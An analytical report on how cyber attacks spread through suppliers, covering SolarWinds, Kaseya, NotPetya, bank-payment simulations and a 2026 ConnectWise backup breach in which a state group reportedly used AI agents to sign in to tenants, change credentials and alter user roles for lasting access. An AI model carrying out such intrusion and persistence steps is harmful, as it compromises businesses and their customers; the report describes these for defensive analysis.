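Attackers also seem to be getting faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, cites a tracker in which the average time from a flaw's publication to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. That probably exaggerates the change, because the April 2026 figure includes only flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication. Others published that month may not be exploited for a year, which would raise the average. Even a much smaller fall would put a firm that takes 43 days to patch at greater risk.

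### Where installation falls behind

British businesses differ a lot by size in how ready they are to act on a warning. These are the shares that DSIT and the Home Office found in late 2025:

| Measure | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of applying security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Two-factor login | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
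| List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Some monitoring of systems or users | 48% | 80% | 91% |

Most British businesses are very small, so the first column mainly describes them. Only 14% of micro businesses had given staff training in the past year, compared with 33% of small ones.

The first row covers patching policy, which may differ from what firms do. A shop whose laptops update automatically may be fully patched without a policy, while a large company with a 14-day rule may miss that deadline on hundreds of servers. The true gap in patching could therefore be narrower than the table suggests. The gaps in training and two-factor login are harder to discount, and they matter because patching doesn't protect against stolen passwords.

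Many firms were far from using AI for defence even before Project Glasswing. The survey found that only 21% of businesses had adopted any AI tools, for security or anything else, and 45% thought AI was not relevant to them. The share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks had also fallen, from 48% to 41% in a year.

Industrial equipment is slow to patch for reasons mostly unrelated to a firm's size. Updating the computer that controls a water pump may mean stopping the pump, and some machines are so old that their makers no longer issue patches. IAPS cites a survey of 150 respondents in which only 15% of organisations patched such systems at least monthly. Almost half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about downtime. The survey came from TXOne Networks, which sells security products for industrial systems and benefits if customers think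 patching is not enough. I would give little weight to the 15%, but the reasons for delay are believable without it.

The best AI tools also reached this equipment late. IAPS noted that Glasswing's launch group appeared to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make much of this equipment. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that offers defenders of industrial systems its models and engineers to work on site, while admitting that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The inclusion of engineers suggests that access to a model was not enough by itself.

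### Do small firms benefit anyway?

Small firms arguably don't need to adopt defensive AI, because their suppliers will do it for them. A dental practice's email probably runs on a large cloud company's servers. When the company fixes a flaw there, it protects every customer at once, whether or not they know about it. Browsers and phones mostly update themselves. A small firm may get a browser fix sooner than a bank, if the bank tests updates before installing them. For software like this, giving Mythos Preview to the biggest makers probably helped dental practices more than giving it to the practices themselves would have.

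Small organisations could also benefit through their security vendors. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Anthropic's plans to build the model into products that defenders already use. Customers would receive a suggested patch or an alert without dealing with the model directly, which would also make misuse harder. Anthropic called the work early, and its announcement is weak evidence that small firms will get much protection from it.

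MSPs already do some of this work with older tools. A medium-sized construction business told the British survey's interviewers that its MSP had started looking for and fixing flaws. Other organisations with small teams valued having someone on call around the clock. If MSPs add AI to these services, thousands of customers could benefit without hiring anyone. It is unclear how many MSPs have done so.

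The argument is much weaker for specialised software. A twelve-person company that makes records software for clinics is unlikely to have been a Glasswing partner, and the clinics cannot install a patch that the company has not written. Free scanning of open-source code helps with the components the company borrowed but not with the code it wrote. Its customers may not push for better security either. Only 22% of British businesses considered cyber security to a large extent when buying software. One medium-sized firm told interviewers that it had bought a new customer-management system even after pointing out that it lacked multi-factor login.

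Automatic updates also don't fix an administrator account with too many permissions or an old server that everyone has forgotten. If the maker of an MSP's remote management software publishes a critical patch, the hospital and the two hundred other customers have to wait for the MSP to install it on its own server.

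## How one compromised supplier opens the way into its customers

An intruder who takes over an MSP's management server can control its customers' computers. An intruder who takes over another kind of supplier may get whatever access that supplier has. A software maker can send new code to everyone who uses its product, and a company that backs up its customers' email can read it.

Attackers reached customers through SolarWinds's software updates in 2020, Kaseya's remote management software in 2021, and ConnectWise's backup service in October 2026. The best-known figures, 18,000 customers for SolarWinds and 2,250 tenants for ConnectWise, count those the attackers could have harmed or tried to reach. The attackers are known to have harmed far fewer.

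### Software updates: SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a set of programs for monitoring and managing networks. Many US federal agencies used it. Like most software, Orion needed regular updates, and customers installed them assuming that anything SolarWinds sent was safe.

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service exploited that assumption. Its intruders were in SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government. They first added test code to Orion to see whether they could. From February 2020, they put hidden code into a file that SolarWinds later included in its updates and sent out without noticing. On a customer's network, the code worked as a backdoor, a concealed way for the intruders to get in from outside.

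GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports the company's estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received an altered update. In February 2021, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said the intruders had gone on to exploit 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). If the intruders reached all of these through the update, they exploited about 0.6% of the customers that received it.

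The other 17,900 or so had a backdoor on their networks, but investigators had by then found no evidence that anyone had used it. These customers still had to spend money removing it and looking for signs of an intruder. But counting all 18,000 as victims of spying would overstate its extent more than a hundredfold.

GAO says the intruders picked high-value customers because their main purpose was espionage. They also had reason to leave the others alone, because each extra intrusion was another chance to be noticed, and discovery at one customer could end their access to all of them. The operation ended in roughly this way after the security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that someone had tampered with Orion. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for almost two years.

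The intruders had complete access to files and email at the agencies and companies they chose to exploit, NBC Washington reported. Some of these companies made technology products themselves, and Neuberger warned that the intruders could use those products to get into more organisations.

Microsoft and other companies redirected traffic away from the internet domain the intruders used to control the backdoor, and CISA issued an emergency directive on 13 December 2020 telling federal agencies how to respond. These measures stopped the backdoor from working but could not remove an intruder who had already set up another way in. GAO later cautioned that the Russians might still have undiscovered access to some networks, as SC Media reported. The evidence was also limited because agencies had kept different amounts of data about activity on their systems, and an agency with poor records might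 never be able to show that its network was clean.

The attack complicates the advice to install updates quickly. A customer that followed the NCSC's advice to patch within 14 days would have installed the backdoor, while one that ignored every update would have avoided it. Waiting a few weeks would have made little difference, because months passed before anyone noticed the backdoor. Delaying updates also leaves a firm exposed to published flaws, which attackers exploit far more often than they corrupt updates. A better precaution would have been to stop the Orion server from contacting unfamiliar internet addresses, since the intruders could not use the backdoor until it had contacted them.

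### Remote management: Kaseya

Most of the businesses harmed through Kaseya had probably never heard of it. They had hired an MSP to manage their computers, and the MSP had chosen Kaseya's remote management software.

On Friday 2 July 2021, the ransomware gang REvil exploited flaws in that software to take over management servers that Kaseya's customers ran on their own premises. It then used the servers to install ransomware on the computers they managed. The gang did not need to break into Kaseya's own network. The attack combined a common-cause failure among the providers with contagion to their customers.

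The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns* reports that the ransomware hit 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and around 1,500 businesses downstream, an average of 25 for each direct customer. Robert Cioffi, co-founder of Progressive Computing, an MSP in Yonkers, New York, recalled in an interview with Burke (2026) for *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact In ConnectWise Cloud Backup* that the ransomware hit all 80 of his company's customers.

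Kaseya said at the time that its customers managed 800,000 to 1,000,000 small businesses, which would put the 1,500 at less than 0.2% of the total. A small firm choosing an MSP that used Kaseya was therefore unlikely to be among the victims, but once the gang controlled its MSP's server, the firm was almost certain to be hit.

The most visible harm was in Sweden, where the supermarket chain Coop closed most of its about 800 shops because the tills stopped working. Coop did not use Kaseya's software itself, but a company that supplied its till systems did. Coop would count as one of the 1,500 businesses, the same as a dental practice.

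Kaseya told its customers to switch off their management servers that day, and it took its own hosted version offline as a precaution. This limited the spread but did not restore computers that REvil had already encrypted. Their owners could rebuild them from backups, if they had any, or obtain a decryption key. The gang demanded $70 million for a key that would work for every victim.

Kaseya got such a key on 21 July, saying it came from a "trusted third party" and that it had not paid a ransom. In September, the Washington Post reported that the FBI had obtained the key soon after the attack by accessing the gang's servers. The bureau had then held it back for almost three weeks while it planned an operation against REvil, because releasing the key would have revealed that access. The gang's websites went offline in mid-July, before the operation could begin, so the delay slowed victims'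 recovery and achieved little. The FBI could hardly have known that would happen, and a successful operation might have spared a larger number of future victims.

The key came too late to help some firms. Volunteers from other MSPs helped Progressive Computing restore most of its customers' computers within 17 days, two days before Kaseya had the key. Cioffi later set up a volunteer group to help other providers in the same position. A small MSP has far too few staff to rebuild the computers of 80 customers at once, even if every customer has good backups.

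The same weakness appeared again this August, when criminals began spreading ransomware through N-central, a remote management tool from N-able that thousands of MSPs use. Microsoft thought a group it calls Storm-1175 was probably exploiting a new flaw, which gave anyone full control of an N-central server without a login. N-able detected the first attack on 31 July. Attackers found a way around its initial patch, so it issued an emergency fix on 2 August and another on 6 August.

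After the fixes became available, the security company Huntress found that more than half of the cloud-hosted N-central servers it could check were unpatched, as were 28.6% of those that MSPs hosted themselves. Huntress suggested that some MSPs might have to turn N-central off, but warned that they would lose their means of patching and reaching customers' computers "when they may be needed most". REvil's victims had faced the same problem in 2021, because the ransomware spread through the tool their MSPs would normally have used to repair the damage. Neither N-able nor Huntress has published a count of the businesses harmed through N-central.

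### Access to cloud accounts: ConnectWise

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers (MSPs). One of its products, Cloud Backup, copies the data that small firms keep in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online service for email and documents. The app needs permission to read mailboxes, files and the list of users, and to write data so that it can restore what a customer has lost. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that anyone holding the app's credential, which works like a password for a program, has the same access to every tenant (a customer's Microsoft 365 environment) that has approved the app.

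In October 2026, an attacker had that credential. Each firm's data was in a separate tenant, but this didn't protect them because they had all given the same app access. Two-factor login didn't help either, because it checks the identity of a person logging in, and no person was logging in. ConnectWise kept the credential in its own Microsoft account, so customers could not have leaked it or seen anyone steal it.

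On 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, the attacker signed in to one tenant after another, a few seconds apart. Researchers at Huntress thought this looked like a script working through a list. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity the same day. By 17 October it had found unauthorised access to the identities of its backup apps, and it took the service offline, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*.

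Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, its name for a Chinese state-aligned group that mainly steals data. It said the group had used ARTEX, the AI attack tool that criminals had been adopting since August. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reported that Microsoft linked the attack to the group by matching internet addresses from the attack with those in its other investigations of the group.

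Microsoft said in a post that after signing in to some tenants, the AI agents explored the account, changed app credentials so that they could return later, and altered users' roles and privileges (quoted in Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). An attacker could therefore take control of a firm's whole account through its backup app.

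#### How many tenants did the attacker get into?

Microsoft said that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, and the FBI said that the attack "enabled access" to the same number. That figure is not a count of confirmed breaches. According to Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, Microsoft said elsewhere in its post that the group had attempted to get into these tenants. Microsoft did not disclose how many attempts succeeded.

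The closest thing to a count of intrusions comes from Huntress, which had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by the evening of 16 October. It later reviewed more than 10,000 tenants that had ConnectWise apps and whose records it could see. It found sign-in activity from the attacker in more than 1,000 and apparently successful sign-ins in more than 300. The last figure is not an exact count of intrusions, because some of those tenants did not have the app installed, so the attacker would have had nothing to access there, and because Huntress could not see every affected tenant.

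Over 2,300 ConnectWise partners, mostly MSPs, lost the backup service while it was offline, the company's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, told Kovar (2026) in *ConnectWise CTO*. Each partner may have dozens of customers. The figure is easy to confuse with Microsoft's 2,250, which is a separate count.

No one has published a count of the tenants from which the attacker took data, and a complete count may never exist. The attacker used the stolen credential to connect directly to customers' accounts, so ConnectWise cannot see what happened there, and each MSP has to check its own customers. Dustin Bolander, who runs an MSP and a company that insures others, told Burke that some firms have been breached without realising it. Bolander's businesses stand to gain if MSPs worry more about security, but his claim is plausible because few small firms have anyone to look for a breach.

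#### How fast was it?

Kapko traced the peak of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which news reports of the ConnectWise attack often mention, to a separate campaign in the days just before it. Over four days, Storm-0940 tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 failed attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, and the campaign was unsuccessful. Microsoft gave the same rate for the 2,250 tenants.

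At 2,900 attempts a minute, the agents would have tried each of the 2,250 tenants once in about 47 seconds. Spread over the 141 minutes that Huntress recorded, the attempts would have come about four seconds apart, which fits the gap of a few seconds that Huntress observed. The slower pace therefore looks more likely for the ConnectWise attack, unless the agents made many attempts at each tenant. Even that pace would be much too fast for anyone to intervene by hand.

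Microsoft also reported that in several attacks in the group's wider campaign since September, the attackers took under three hours to go from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access. This figure is not an average, and Microsoft said most of the group's targeting failed.

#### What stopped it

When ConnectWise shut down Cloud Backup on 17 October, it also withdrew the app's access to customers' tenants, which made the stolen credential useless. Raissipour told Burke that revoking the credential "does not mean partners are safe", because an attacker who has been inside an account can create other ways back in. ConnectWise held training sessions every two hours around the clock and showed thousands of partners how to look for them.

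The service returned on 28 October, after 11 days. ConnectWise found no sign that the attacker had damaged existing backups. It replaced its credentials, added monitoring and extended two-factor login to its test accounts, a couple of which didn't have it. It is unclear whether those accounts had anything to do with the theft.

Customers could have done little to prevent the attack, but they could have limited their exposure by removing apps they no longer used. Progressive Computing, the MSP whose 80 customers were hit in the Kaseya attack, took several hours to confirm that it was safe this time. One customer had a product from the same family, but it was already disabled. The MSP now reviews the apps connected to every customer's account, which Cioffi called a lot of work.

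### Speed, selectivity and harm

"Exposed" and "harmed" mean something different in each of these attacks, so the percentages below are only a rough guide.

| | SolarWinds | Kaseya | ConnectWise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers exposed | Nearly 18,000 | All businesses managed from the hijacked servers | At least 2,250 tenants, possibly over 10,000 |
| Customers harmed | About 109 exploited | Up to 1,500 hit with ransomware | Over 300 apparently successful sign-ins |
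| Share harmed | About 0.6% | 100% at one MSP with 80 customers | About 3% of the tenants Huntress reviewed |
| Time until someone noticed | About nine months after the hidden code went in | Same day | Same day |

The share for ConnectWise depends heavily on the denominator. The 300 sign-ins are about 3% of the tenants that Huntress reviewed, but about 30% of those where it saw the attacker try to sign in, which is a better guide to how often the stolen credential worked. The 3% figure is closer to the risk that a typical firm with a ConnectWise app faced, although some of the 10,000 tenants may have had only apps that the attacker could not use.

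Huntress's customers pay for monitoring, so they are probably better protected than most small firms. This should skew the sample less here than it would in many attacks, because the credential worked however well a customer had defended its own account.

How selective an attacker is depends mostly on what it wants. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, and each additional victim is a possible payment, so REvil had no reason to spare any of Progressive Computing's customers. The Russian spies wanted secrets from a few governments and companies and needed to stay hidden to get them.

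Storm-0940 doesn't fit this pattern well. Its main aim is also data theft, but it tried thousands of tenants within hours and attracted attention the same day. The group may have expected to lose the credential quickly and wanted to use it while it could. Or it may have wanted lasting access to as many accounts as possible and planned to pick out the interesting ones later. AI agents make this second strategy more practical because they can set up that access in each account.

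Customers need different defences against the quick attacks and the slow one. For months during the SolarWinds attack, better monitoring at any one victim could have exposed the whole operation. In the other two attacks, most of the damage or access came within hours, so a customer's best protection was what it had arranged beforehand, such as backups that an intruder could not reach and an MSP that kept its customers' systems separate.

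### What AI changed

AI had less to do with the speed of the ConnectWise attack than one might infer from the figures. An attacker with a credential that works in thousands of tenants can use an ordinary script to try it on each one in turn. REvil reached 1,500 businesses without AI agents in 2021. *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers abusing another ConnectWise product in November 2026 hit 288 computers in 48 organisations within 90 minutes. None of the investigators mentioned AI.

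AI probably made more difference after the attackers had signed in. Every firm's account is arranged differently, and someone who wants to stay in it has to find out who the administrators are, which apps are connected and which changes will go unnoticed. Ransomware attackers can skip most of this because they encrypt whatever they find, but spies can't. Besides secrecy, a shortage of skilled people may be one reason the SolarWinds intruders exploited only about 109 of the organisations open to them.

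Suppose a skilled person needs one working day to explore an account and set up lasting access. Doing this for 300 accounts would take that person more than a year. If an AI agent needed three hours per account, 100 copies running at once would finish in nine hours. The three hours comes from Microsoft's fastest cases, and the other figures are invented. The example shows why an attacker with AI agents might try to set up lasting access to every account instead of choosing a few.

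The evidence that this happened at ConnectWise is limited. Microsoft said that agents did more than sign in at "some" customers, without saying how many. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* described its data as consistent with Microsoft's account but characterised the attack as scripted tools steered by a human operator. Both could be right, since ARTEX is a tool that a person directs. But nobody can say how much labour the agents saved without knowing how many people Storm-0940 used.

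Speed makes human oversight less useful. Raissipour told Kovar that signs of an attack that once built up over hours now appear in bursts lasting seconds, too fast for people reading logs to keep up. The dates support Raissipour, although a company that has just suffered a breach has an obvious interest in presenting the attacker as unusually fast. The burst of sign-ins that Huntress recorded lasted less than two and a half hours, and ConnectWise shut the service down two days later.

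A scripted attack would also have beaten that response, and the remedy is much the same with or without AI. The backup app normally connected from inside Microsoft's cloud, while the attacker connected from an outside hosting company. An automatic rule that blocked the app whenever it connected from somewhere unfamiliar might have stopped the attack within seconds. ConnectWise and Microsoft were better placed to write such a rule than customers, who could hardly have been expected to write one for every app they use.

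Storm-0940 used AI but was not stealthy. On 11 October, its password guessing caused more than 111,000 failed logins, and nearly 98% of the responses in that campaign came from accounts that were already locked. A careful human attacker would have stopped much earlier. The Russian intruders at SolarWinds did not have these AI tools and stayed hidden for far longer.

### Were these suppliers weak nodes?

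The attackers chose these three companies mainly for their reach. None of them was small, and none was the weakest node in its network. Many of Kaseya's downstream customers were small businesses that surely would have been easier to break into than Kaseya's software.

A supplier can still be a weak node relative to particular customers. FireEye's business was detecting intruders, but foreign spies got into it through SolarWinds, a maker of network software, which was evidently easier than breaking in directly. SolarWinds may well have been better defended than a typical company among the 18,000 customers.

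The events of October suggest something similar about ConnectWise. Storm-0940 spent four days guessing passwords at eight organisations without success. The next day, it was signing in to hundreds of tenants through ConnectWise's app. The comparison is imperfect, because the password campaign may have had different targets and the credential may have been hard to steal. But it does show that a customer's strong passwords do little to stop an attacker who comes in through a supplier.

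It is harder to establish whether attackers also use small, poorly defended firms to reach larger ones. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX's agents can map which organisations trust one another, and that attackers could break into weaker vendors and move from there into large companies. It also listed stolen vendor logins among the methods attackers have already used with the tool. The FBI did not name the vendors or say how big they were, so its notice is better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they often start with small firms.

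The clearest documented case dates from 2013, when intruders stole a login from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and used it to get into the network of the US retailer Target. They took about 40 million payment card numbers. Fazio had access to Target's systems for billing, contracts and project management, none of which required access to the tills. A 2014 report by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee criticised Fazio for apparently weak security and Target for failing to separate its most sensitive systems from those that contractors could reach.

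The Target breach shows that attackers can get into a very large company through a small supplier, even when the company spends heavily on security. It is not evidence of how common this is. Investigators have more reason to trace an intrusion to its origin when the victim is a large retailer, and a small supplier may have no records left to examine.

ConnectWise traced the attack on 48 organisations in November 2026 to the abuse of RMM+, an independent developer's add-on for ConnectWise's remote access tool, ScreenConnect. About 400 of the company's partners had an add-on from that family installed. There is no evidence that anyone broke into the developer, so this is not a clear case of a compromised supplier. Huntress suspected stolen logins or hijacked sessions. Another security company, Blackpoint Cyber, found that the attackers' toolkit exploited a ScreenConnect flaw that a patch already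 fixed, so the victims were probably organisations that had not installed the patch.

The way the malware spread in some of these attacks is more worrying for an MSP. An infected computer could infect the machine of a technician who connected to it, so malware can also spread from customer to supplier. An attacker could use a dental practice that nobody would attack for its own sake to get into its MSP, and from there into a hospital.

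The earlier example assumed that a breach at a dental practice affected nobody else. Suppose instead that the MSP has 200 small customers, each with a 10% chance of a breach in any year, and that one breach in a thousand spreads to the MSP. That adds about two percentage points a year to the MSP's risk (200 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.02), doubling its original 2%. If one breach in a hundred spread, the added risk would be nearly 20 points. Most of the risk to an MSP with well-defended systems could then come from its customers, unless its technicians connect to them from machines that cannot infect the rest of its network.

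## How losses spread when a supplier stops working

After the attack on Synnovis, their blood-testing supplier, London hospitals cancelled procedures because they lacked test results, even though their own computers worked. An attack can also hurt the victim's own suppliers. If a car maker's systems fail, the firm that makes its seats has nowhere to deliver them. If the car maker also cannot process invoices, the seat firm may have to wait for last month's payment while its wages and rent fall due. How much each business loses depends largely on whether it can buy or sell elsewhere and how long its cash lasts.

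### NotPetya: from tax software to the world's ports

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. It targeted Ukraine and entered through M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), reports that about a million businesses used the program, or 80% of those in the country. The attackers stole a password from an employee of Intellect Service, the Ukrainian firm that made M.E.Doc, and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid backdoors in M.E.Doc's updates, as other Russian intruders later did at SolarWinds.

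Intellect Service is a better example of a weak supplier than SolarWinds, Kaseya or ConnectWise. Its customers included the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies, which used its M.E.Doc software because the government required it.

One of those companies was Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. The malware spread from a computer in its Odessa office to the rest of the company within minutes because the network had few internal barriers. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a security redesign but never carried it out.

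Seventeen of Maersk's 76 port terminals stopped working. Cranes could not load or unload ships, lorries queued at the gates, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. Maersk also lost its booking system, its main source of shipping revenue. The malware had wiped almost all of the roughly 150 servers that controlled access to the network, and the recovery team had no other backup. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. Staff kept much of the business going with paper records, WhatsApp and personal email, and by the company's account it lost only 20% of its shipping volume.

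NotPetya interrupted manufacturing, research and sales at the drug company Merck, which could not supply some vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FedEx's European subsidiary, TNT Express, was still doing some work by hand six weeks later.

### What the customers lost

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, measured what NotPetya cost companies it had not infected. From company filings and more than 4,500 news articles, they identified eight listed firms that the malware had hit directly and whose trading partners they could trace. Together, these firms reported losses of about $1.8 billion, three-quarters of it at Merck ($670 million), FedEx ($400 million) and Maersk ($300 million).

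The study used a database of almost a million trading relationships, mostly between large companies, to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight firms. It compared each one with unconnected companies of similar size in the same industry and country, before and after the attack. In the study's example, two similar American companies make medical equipment, but one ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine. If their profits moved together until 2017 and then the Maersk customer's fell behind, the difference is an estimate of what the attack cost it.

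Customers' yearly operating profits, measured as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical company's profit rate. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. Profits at the two groups had followed similar paths before the attack, which makes it more likely that the attack caused the difference.

Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. They call this conservative, but it is much less certain than the finding that profits fell. Their summary statistics imply that the affected customers had combined yearly profits of about $560 billion and assets of about $9.1 trillion. The $7.3 billion appears to be 1.3% of the profits, but the study estimated the fall in profits as a share of assets. 1.3% of the assets would be about $118 billion, which is hard to believe for a stoppage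 of a few weeks. The estimated fall gives every customer equal weight, so it is probably a poor guide to the giant companies that own most of the assets. The direct losses are uncertain too. Steinberg and colleagues put Merck's at $870 million, which would lower the ratio from 4 to about 3.6.

### Where the losses stopped

The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. Customers with one to four suppliers in the disrupted firm's industry saw profits fall by 2.9 points relative to assets, while those with five or more showed no measurable loss. Losses were also larger when the disrupted supplier spent heavily on research, which Crosignani and colleagues used as a sign that its products were hard to replace.

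They found no significant effect on the eight firms' suppliers, or on the customers of the affected customers. If losses had kept growing fourfold at each step, the $7.3 billion would have become $29 billion at the next step and $117 billion at the one after.

Borrowing helps to explain why. Affected customers in the United States drew more on existing credit lines. Banks considered them riskier and charged them more, but they kept paying on time and did not cut jobs or investment compared with similar firms. Within six months they had also formed 13–15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable firms. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021) notes that the malware had not hit the banks that lent to these customers. The economy was also growing. Losses could have spread further if the attack had also stopped the banks or had come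 during a recession.

The finding of no significant effect on suppliers does not rule out some harm. In the main comparison, suppliers' profits fell by 0.5 points, and the margin of error includes a fall almost as large as the customers'. Other comparisons gave results closer to zero. The data provide little information about small private companies, which are the least likely to have a credit line or a second big customer. Steinberg and colleagues cite the head of an American trucking association, who estimated that truckers and trucking companies lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody reimbursed.

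In *Pirates without Borders*, a conference discussion of an earlier draft, Gofman (2020) gave reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. That draft counted ten directly hit firms and put customers' losses at $10 billion. Gofman wanted a more closely matched comparison group and pointed out that the stoppage lasted weeks while the study measured profits over two years, when other things could have gone wrong for the same companies. The revised version partly addresses these concerns by reporting similar results when the comparison firms also had suppliers in the same industries as the firms directly hit, but it still uses yearly profits.

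Gofman noted that the study left out most of the damage in Ukraine, where NotPetya hit more than 22 banks, six power companies and at least four hospitals in Kyiv. Maersk also reimbursed some customers, including one that received a seven-figure cheque, so those customers' profits understate the disruption. Gofman worried most that regulators would take the limited spread as proof that cyber attacks don't threaten financial stability, and he urged them to test for an event 100 times larger than NotPetya. That multiple is a guess, but the study covers only one attack, in fairly good conditions.

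NotPetya is therefore good evidence that losses can be larger outside the attacked firms than inside them. It does little to support claims that losses cascade through an economy without limit, because they faded where companies had other suppliers or could borrow. Payments between banks are a harder test of whether losses fade, because a bank that is owed money by another bank can't get that payment from anyone else.

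### When a bank cannot send payments

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) called *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* a "pre-mortem" because no attack of the kind they feared had happened. They took the payments that US banks made in 2018 through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, and recalculated each day as if one bank could receive money but not send it. That bank would absorb cash that other banks were counting on. The study focused on the five most active banks because they sent about half of all payments by value.

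A bank counted as "impaired" if its reserves at the end of the day fell below

average over the past 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much a bank's reserves usually vary. A bank that normally ends the day with $10 billion, give or take $1 billion, would count as impaired if its reserves fell below $8 billion. It would then be unusually short of cash but far from bankrupt.

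Stopping one of the top five banks for a day impaired only 6% of other banks on average, but those affected included some of the largest. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the published version of the study, reports an average spillover of 31% of the network, lower than the 38% of bank assets in the 2021 draft. Both figures circulate because the draft is still widely available.

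These results assume that the other banks keep paying as usual. If they hold back payments to protect themselves, the number of impaired banks rises only slightly, but the unmade payments can exceed 2.5 times daily US economic output. Much of that total is the attacked bank's own payments. In the draft, the payments that other banks withheld averaged about 0.75 times daily output.

#### Could small banks cause the same trouble?

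Large banks spend heavily on security and face stricter supervision, so an attacker might prefer easier targets. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked among smaller banks for the smallest group that would impair at least one of the top five if stopped together.

| Banks stopped | Days in 2018 when this was possible | Typical (median) number of banks needed |
|---|---|---|
| US banks with under $10 billion in assets | 23 of 250 | 5 |
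| The same, plus foreign banks' US branches of that size | 180 of 250 | 2 |
| US banks with $10–50 billion | 101 of 250 | 3 |
| The same, plus foreign banks' US branches of that size | 250 of 250 | 1 |

A loss of payments from small US banks could have pushed a large bank past its threshold on 9% of days. The median number of small banks needed on those days was 5, but the average was 24 because a few days required more than 100. To choose the right banks and day, an attacker would need payment records that the researchers saw only afterwards. On some of those days the large bank was probably already close to its threshold, so a modest loss of incoming payments was enough.

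Including foreign banks' branches makes the result look much more alarming, but a branch with few US assets may belong to one of the world's largest banks. Such a branch sends far more payments than its US assets suggest, and there is no particular reason to think it is easy to break into.

Small banks also report fewer incidents. The Richmond Fed (2026) found that 10–15% of banks with over $10 billion in assets typically report at least one cyber incident, compared with about 2% of those under $1 billion. Attackers may prefer large banks, or small banks may fail to notice intrusions. Either way, 24 separate break-ins on the same carefully chosen day seem very unlikely.

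A shared supplier is a more plausible way to stop many banks at once. Eisenbach and colleagues used confidential client lists to simulate the failure of a technology provider that served several large and medium-sized banks. On average, the failure impaired banks holding 60% of the banking system's assets, apparently including the provider's own clients. In a smaller, real case, a 2023 ransomware attack on one cloud provider caused outages at 60 US credit unions, according to an International Monetary Fund article republished by Blueprint. Credit unions account for less than 0.5% of Fedwire payments, so the outages were more of a problem for their members than for the banking system.

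#### A real outage

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) studies an attack that took a technology provider to US banks offline for several days. Banks that used the provider could not send payments through it, but backup arrangements at the banks and the provider cut the disruption by more than half. Large banks coped better than small ones.

Banks that did not use the provider still ran short of cash because expected payments did not arrive. They drew on their reserves or borrowed, including from the Federal Reserve, according to an earlier version of the study by Kotidis and Schreft (2023). Banks could also send payments after normal hours, which helped prevent the shortage from spreading further.

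The event supports the pre-mortem's basic mechanism, since cash shortages did reach banks with no connection to the provider. But the real banks had another way to send payments, more time to send them and somewhere to borrow, all of which the simulation leaves out. As of January 2025, no cyber attack had caused "truly systemic consequences" for the US financial system, according to *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025).

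### Change Healthcare: one intermediary, many unpaid bills

Many US hospitals and doctors bill insurers through an intermediary. One of the largest is Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group. A ransomware attack in February 2024 forced it to shut down its systems. *The Cyberattack on Change Healthcare*, a brief by Fliegelman and Stemp for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that the shutdown disrupted critical operations and payments across the healthcare sector.

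Doctors could still treat patients and insurers still had the money to pay, but clinics that couldn't submit claims weren't paid for work they had already done. In a survey of almost 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% told the American Hospital Association that the attack had hurt them financially, and 74% reported effects on patient care. The true shares may be lower, because the association was lobbying for government help at the time and hospitals chose whether to answer.

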